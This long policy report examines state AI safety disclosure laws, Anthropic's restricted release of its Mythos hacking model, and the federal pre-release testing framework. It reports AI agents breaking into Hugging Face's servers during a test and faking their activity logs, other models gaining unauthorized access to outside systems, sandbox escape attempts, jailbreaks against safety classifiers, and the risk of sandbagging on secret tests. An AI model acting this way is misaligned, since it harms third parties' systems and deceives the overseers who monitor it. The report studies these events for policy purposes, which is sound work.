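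New York prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and contains nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar filing requirement.

Under general business law, California's Attorney General can also ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and a judge might order a company to withhold a model until it published a missing report. This would be a new use of that power, and a company that had completed its paperwork would face little risk from it.

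Suppose that extortionists use the large company's model to shut down a hospital network, and several patients are injured. The company would probably not have to report this to any of the three states, because people directed the attack and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold. It would have to report if the model had escaped the company's control and caused the same injuries. California would then allow 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois would allow 72 hours from when the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the danger to life were imminent, all three states would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

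### Enforcement so far

The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of SB 53, and it led to no mandatory report. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 of the company's agents found a hidden message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers, according to Mission Local. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

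California's reading is defensible, but others are possible. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, which seems to fit. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so this exception may not have applied. The stronger ground for the state's view is that the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and people can reasonably disagree about whether it did. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped if their officials had read it the same way.

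The public learned about the break-in from OpenAI and from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI chose to give access. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and SB 53 did not require them to report those incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

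Outsiders can't easily check companies' incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, starting on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in late summer and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena seeks more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta said in an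 interview that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). An incident that was not reportable could still lead to a penalty if OpenAI failed to follow its own framework or misled the public about it. California appears not to have fined or sued any company under SB 53 so far, and the other two laws have yet to take effect.

### Disclosure without a safety standard

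Critics argue that these laws require companies to describe their safety practices but not to make them adequate. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. A low score was likely, because the principles come from a framework that asks for much more than disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the more practical objection that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

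Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues add that acting too early could entrench bad policies, and that the evidence companies disclose can improve later policies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 also makes competition fairer, since a competitor cannot save money by doing less than the major companies already claim to do.

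The critics somewhat understate the effect of SB 53, which makes a company's own framework binding. But this creates a poor incentive, because a company that promises to delay any model with dangerous cyber capabilities takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. Competition for customers and public pressure may push the other way, but the statutes give companies more reason to draft cautiously than to release models cautiously. The defense based on evidence is also weaker after the summer of 2026, because the law did not require a report on the most informative incident of the year. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

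In early September, three lawmakers behind state AI safety laws (Wiener, Assemblymember Alex Bores of New York and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois) called on leading companies to make an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). They had to ask for a voluntary agreement because none of their laws can impose a delay.

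California may try to change that in 2027. On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker and Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would add transparency duties and restrict some uses of computing resources (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). Other new bills would create independent oversight of frontier developers or target AI systems that improve themselves (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Some of these proposals could conflict with Obernolte and Trahan's draft federal bill if Congress passes it as written.

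## How did companies decide who could use models with strong hacking abilities?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, under a program called Project Glasswing. No law required Anthropic to restrict access this way. In June the company publicly released a successor with filters against hacking, and kept a version without those filters for vetted defenders. That arrangement was still in place in November. OpenAI also reserves its strongest cyber capabilities for users it has approved.

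### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. The company wanted defenders to repair the most important software first. It also lacked filters that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less capable model.

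Anthropic worried more about a model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but it almost never turned a flaw into a working exploit by itself. Mythos could turn flaws into exploits by itself and link several exploits into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release.

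Companies consider both a model's abilities and its safeguards when deciding who can use it. Staff test what the model can do without safeguards. If the results pass the level the company considers dangerous, the company asks whether its filters, account checks and monitoring would stop enough of the misuse. If so, it can release the model to everyone; otherwise, it can restrict the model to selected customers or keep it internal. The decision can therefore change even if the model's abilities don't, as happened in June.

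Anthropic's announcement did not give a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. A cut-off based on the company's existing tests would have been of little use, because Mythos had achieved at or near the maximum score on most of them. California's SB 53 also lets developers set such a cut-off themselves.

### Who got access, and on what terms

The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations could use Mythos to scan their own software and open-source projects. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would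 pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

Partners were to share with each other what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter of the model's safety report, says Anthropic also monitored how partners used the model.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's first group of partners had underrepresented power, water, health care and communications. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many in those industries. It looked for partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet its security requirements before they could use the model. NATO and the European Union's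 cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic would not name the new participants, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not check how it had applied its criteria.

Choosing partners by reach makes sense for shared software, because one patch to a browser protects everyone who installs it. It does less for a small water utility that runs old or custom-built systems. When about 200 organizations had Mythos, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

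### What the tests showed

Anthropic used a simple setup to test Claude Mythos Preview, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It put the model in an environment cut off from the internet, with a program and its source code, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without further human help. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total.

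The team compared the models' ability to exploit already patched flaws in one component of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. In another test, on about 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos gained full control of ten fully patched programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that attackers would no longer need much skill.

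Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, and outsiders could not check most of them in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings. Readers will later be able to use these to confirm that the company had the findings in April, but not to judge how serious the findings are.

The best independent evidence of Mythos's hacking ability came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI gave Mythos exercises in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

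AISI also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but failed on a second simulation involving industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos that finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

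These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, AISI capped how much computation each attempt could use, and expected better results with more computation, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

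Independent tests before release also depend on the company's cooperation. In September, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

### What defenders found and fixed

In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say in the update how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

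Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
| Of the reported flaws, patched | 75 |

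About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which is a low error rate for automated bug-hunting. But fewer than two-thirds were both real and as serious as Mythos had estimated. The model's severity ratings had seemed more accurate in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of them in a smaller sample of 198 cases.

The number of patches matters more for release decisions. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but it also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked it to slow down. Limited release gives defenders time, and open-source projects were short of people to write and check fixes. Giving more people access to Mythos would not have solved that shortage unless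 the model also did much of the patching. By June, many partners were using it to write patches.

### The split between Fable and Mythos

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

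Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers, AI systems that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict at first. According to Anthropic's safety report, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which lacks the classifiers for hacking. The public thus got most of the new model's abilities, but little of its added hacking ability unless someone got past the classifiers.

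Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the filters for many kinds of request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress toward one in a brief testing period. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. So it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

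Anthropic's safeguards went from missing to "robust enough" in a week. The company said that it had been improving them for months and had accepted overly broad filters to release sooner. That is plausible, but no outside standard defined "robust enough", so the release date depended on Anthropic's own judgment. The Commerce Department disagreed with that judgment three days later, and its export controls took both models offline. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak that had prompted the controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

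Anthropic kept the split in later versions while it changed how organizations could get the restricted model:

| 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Who could use the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview | About 50 selected organizations, then about 200 |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing members |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | A small set of vetted organizations; from October, security teams could apply |
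| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations that apply |

In August, Anthropic also began to let business customers use Mythos 5 without direct access to the model, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests patches for a person to approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can instruct the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and fixes cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit. The list would still help an attacker who had scanned someone else's software, so the product is safe only if customers scan code they own.

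In October, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the filters for approved security teams, into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. It announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable was open to all, as in June, and Mythos was available by application to organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. According to Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026), Mythos 5.2 was better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities and tried less often to escape from isolated test environments.

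By then, the Mythos models were no longer the only ones with strong hacking ability. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off on a test of rediscovering known flaws, while Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Opus 5.5 also did better than Mythos 5.1 on a second cyber test. Ordinary customers use Opus 5.5 with safeguards on, so the filters on widely available models now matter at least as much as the limits on who can use Mythos.

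### OpenAI's program and the end of Anthropic's lead

OpenAI already had an access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, when Anthropic announced Mythos. That day, an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would give it only to a small set of companies through that program. OpenAI's Daybreak program for defenders also has different tiers of cyber access, and by November the company had a specialized model called GPT-6 Cyber.

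The two companies' approaches have become more alike. Anthropic first gave access to a single group of partners it chose, and later moved to tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Both companies decide for themselves who counts as a defender.

Anthropic had only a short lead over OpenAI. By mid-May, AISI had tested both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models were well ahead of the pace the institute had estimated in February, when it found that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The newer version of Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI was much closer than that.

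It is hard to say exactly when a competitor caught up with the original Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's November figures, GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, close to Mythos 5.1's 61.7% and well below Mythos 5.2's 76.3%. Each company's models faced different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's clear lead over OpenAI probably lasted between a few weeks and a few months. That is little time for defenders, given that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them in the first six weeks.

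### Marketing, exaggeration and favoritism

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, left open whether the limited release was extreme caution or ingenious marketing. It could easily have been both, since calling a model too dangerous for the public advertises it, and Anthropic planned to charge its partners high prices once their credits ran out. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the evidence about how dangerous the model was matters more than Anthropic's motive.

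Two readers of the same AISI report came to different conclusions. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos was the threat Anthropic described, because AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the report supported Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. Both were right, but about different claims. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws, and the fixes that Mozilla and others shipped are stronger evidence of this than any benchmark. How much damage criminals would have done with it remains uncertain, partly because Anthropic withheld it.

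*Mythos or mirage* (Jowers, 2026), a post on the website of Airbus's security business, raised a more practical complaint. It urged companies to focus on the burdens the model would place on their staff rather than on the marketing. The backlog of unpatched flaws a few days later gave this concern some support.

The charge of favoring large firms is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that security companies now compete partly on access to models, and AI developers control that access. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos from the first day, while most of their smaller competitors did not. Money also matters once a company has access. Willison relayed Drew Breunig's observation that AISI got better results the more it spent on running the model, so defenders may have to outspend attackers to stay safe.

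Anthropic responded that fixing widely shared software protects small users too. It also added a $35 million fund in August for organizations that help secure open-source projects, and opened applications to more security teams in October. These steps widened access considerably, but Anthropic still has a conflict of interest because it decides which other security companies may use Mythos 5.2 while selling its own product, Claude Security, which now runs on that model.

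## What does the federal testing program ask of developers?

The federal program asks developers of the most capable models to let government experts test those models before release, and to work with officials to choose the first outside users. No law requires a developer to agree. CAISI has tested models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409 added a second process in June 2026, in which the NSA director decides which models need special handling. The White House finished the detailed rules for that process in August and has kept them secret.

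### CAISI's agreements and tests

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

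Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. With the safeguards in place, the model might refuse to write an exploit, and testers would not learn whether it could write one for somebody who got past them. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. A company may improve its product after seeing the results, but NIST describes these changes as voluntary and mentions no power to delay a release.

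The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May additions brought in more developers, but not Meta or Nvidia. Transparency then decreased in June, when officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

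Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), cited CAISI's public findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

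Section 3 of the order, as the White House sent it to the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The tests cover only hacking, so the program would exclude a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) defends this focus on the ground that hacking tests have fairly objective results. A model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't, whereas experts still dispute how to measure a model's help with a biological weapon.

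Before deciding that a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model", the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials had to consult NIST when they designed the process, but the director does not have to consult it about individual models. The order does not require the director to wait for a developer to request a decision. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn why its model crossed the threshold.

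Developers can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from this first limited release, not from public release as news reports often describe it. It sets no maximum for the time between the two releases. It also has no rule for cases where officials find a serious danger or don't finish testing within the 30 days. De Mooy (2026) proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the developer should then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons.

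Handing over an unreleased model also carries commercial risk. The order promises "appropriate" protection for confidentiality and intellectual property but leaves the terms to the framework, which Ropes & Gray advised developers to study carefully before joining. The Congressional Research Service said that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract hackers.

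Under the order, developers next "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing in April, before the order existed. The order contains no eligibility criteria and no way for an organization to appeal if officials leave it out.

A separate provision, section 2(d), deals with the flaws that such models find by having the Treasury Department lead a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks which flaws are real, and decides which patches are most urgent. Deconflicting means keeping several organizations from scanning the same program and sending its maintainers the same report. The clearinghouse could help with the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws that Anthropic's scanning exposed in the spring, but Treasury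 did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. The order also seeks grant money to improve flaw detection, which the models already do well, but provides no money for the volunteers who have to repair the flaws.

Companies choose whether to join the clearinghouse. Ropes & Gray warned that courts might order participants to produce the vulnerability data they had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect them from some liability if the information they share falls within its terms.

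The disclaimer on licensing in section 3(c) gave up very little. It covers only "this section", so officials cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. Even without the disclaimer, Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order unless a statute authorized it, as another Just Security article points out.

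### The canceled signing

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 before technology executives in the Oval Office, but he canceled the ceremony hours before it began. Phone calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly changed his mind, according to the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. The draft, which leaked to Gizmodo and others, would have given the government access for up to 90 days. Trump signed the 30-day version on June 2.

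Opponents' most prominent argument against the draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. Industry representatives also said that a longer review would delay products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The main concession was the shorter review window. A narrower worry was that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, but it is less clear whether this worry changed the text. Just Security describes the disclaimer in section 3(c) as an addition, but Tillipman writes that it survived from the draft, and the leaked version already stressed that the process was voluntary.

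The industry reasonably objected to a 90-day review. Anthropic released new versions of its top model every two or three months in 2026, so a full review could have lasted about as long as a model stayed the company's best. Thirty days is probably enough to measure hacking ability, because many copies of a model can attempt the tests at once, but it may be too short to judge whether safeguards will hold. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet a jailbreak led to the export controls three days after the model's release.

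### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official did not explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The next day, White House staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies (Forlini). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). Companies that were not invited could not read the framework.

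Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| | Executive order | Reported contents of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
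| Security during the review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs of who uses the model |
| Who reviews | NSA director designates covered models | Officials from several offices |
| When to submit | While the model is under development, if the developer wishes | As close to public release as possible |
| Trusted partners | Government and developers choose together | Criteria unknown |

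The exclusion of open-weight models is the most surprising part of the framework, because developers cannot recall these models after release. The exclusion may not matter much yet, since the strongest American models are closed and a voluntary American program would have had little influence on Chinese developers. But if an American company trains an open model with Mythos-level hacking ability, the government would not ask the company to submit it for review under the framework as reported. A company that dislikes the review could also avoid it by publishing its model's weights, which would be the worst outcome for security.

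When the program asks for models close to release, testers see nearly the same product that customers will get, so their results are more accurate. But by then the developer has announced plans and made promises to customers, and may be reluctant to change much.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On September 9, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The signatories accepted that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details (ARI 2026). They argued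 that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

The White House did not publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a lot to Britain's AISI, which depends on developers for access. Axios had also reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

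The group Protect Democracy tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and the White House science office, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

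The government's next response, on October 30, released none of the documents but was more useful because it listed the 30 records (60 pages) being withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a May 24 draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority for the program. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, that name trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model.

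Those messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, to September 17. Officials therefore started clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The word "cleared" suggests that the government approves a developer's proposed customers, which goes further than the order's word "collaborate". The list does not show whether officials ever refused a proposed customer.

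### Should the process be secret, and should the NSA lead it?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If developers knew the questions in advance, they could train a model to do badly on them so that it stays below the threshold. Tillipman, who criticizes the program, agrees that companies would quickly game a benchmark whose prompts, attack methods and scoring were public. Attackers would also learn from published tests which techniques worry the government most.

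There is also a case for keeping the partners' names private. The government says it took them from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. Publishing the names would let criminals and foreign spies know whose accounts to steal. In the lawsuit, the government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security".

These reasons apply much less to the rules of the process, such as how long a review can last, what the government may decide at the end, and how a developer can object. De Mooy, who thinks reviewing models before release is reasonable, compares the framework to export controls. For decades the government has published thresholds for encryption strength and computer performance, so companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A public threshold for hacking ability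 would be harder to write than one for encryption, but a deadline or an appeal procedure would not be. The government's claim that it cannot release any part of a seven-page document is therefore hard to believe. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim by early November.

The NSA is well suited to judging hacking ability. Budd praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in the same letter that defended CAISI. The agency also has intelligence on what foreign hackers can already do, which officials need to judge how much a new model would add. CAISI can test a model's skills, but it is small and knows much less about the attackers.

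The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. If NSA testers find a flaw in widely used software, the order does not require them to report it to the clearinghouse. The framework may limit how officials use the models they receive, but outsiders cannot check whether it does. Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they give a model to an American intelligence agency.

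Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common standard, accredited outside laboratories do much of the testing under secure conditions, and the NSA contribute its knowledge of threats in a classified annex. This seems better than the present design because it keeps the NSA's expertise and gives developers a standard they can read. But Congress would have to give CAISI more money and a basis in law, which may explain why the administration chose a quicker route.

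### How federal purchasing could make the program compulsory

Tillipman argues mainly that the government does not need a licensing law to make developers take part, because it is also their customer. The leading developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. Earlier in 2026, they had seen the government label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court then temporarily blocked both measures. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would take part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right".

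She compares the program to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began as White House budget office guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. FedRAMP quickly became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. A cybersecurity certification for defense contractors similarly began as a 2010 executive order and became a clause in Pentagon contracts. Agencies rely on central checks because most of them cannot assess complicated technology themselves, and very few could test a frontier model's hacking ability.

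Suppose an agency wants to buy a programming assistant and two companies bid. The agency gives a higher technical rating to the one whose model has been through the federal review. The other company has broken no rule, but it now has a good reason to join before the next contract. Some years later, the agency makes participation a condition of bidding. Contractors who use AI in federal work may then demand the same from the companies that supply their models, which would extend the requirement to developers without government contracts.

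Parts of this have already happened with other AI rules, without a new statute. After an executive order against "woke AI", the budget office issued principles on unbiased AI, and the Energy Department made compliance with them a condition of contracts and payment. The department's clause applies to subcontractors at every level.

The argument is still a prediction. Tillipman made it in June, before the framework existed, and did not cite any contract that rewards participation. The comparison with FedRAMP is imperfect, because FedRAMP approval certifies that a service meets a security standard, while a covered designation means that a model is dangerous enough to need special handling. Tillipman recognizes this, and expects the credential to come from going through the process. That is plausible, since an official who buys a model that later causes a serious breach would want to point to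 a federal review.

A cloud company can read FedRAMP's public requirements, but an AI developer could lose a contract because of a classified benchmark it has never seen. The developer could challenge the visible terms of the contract, but probably not the benchmark.

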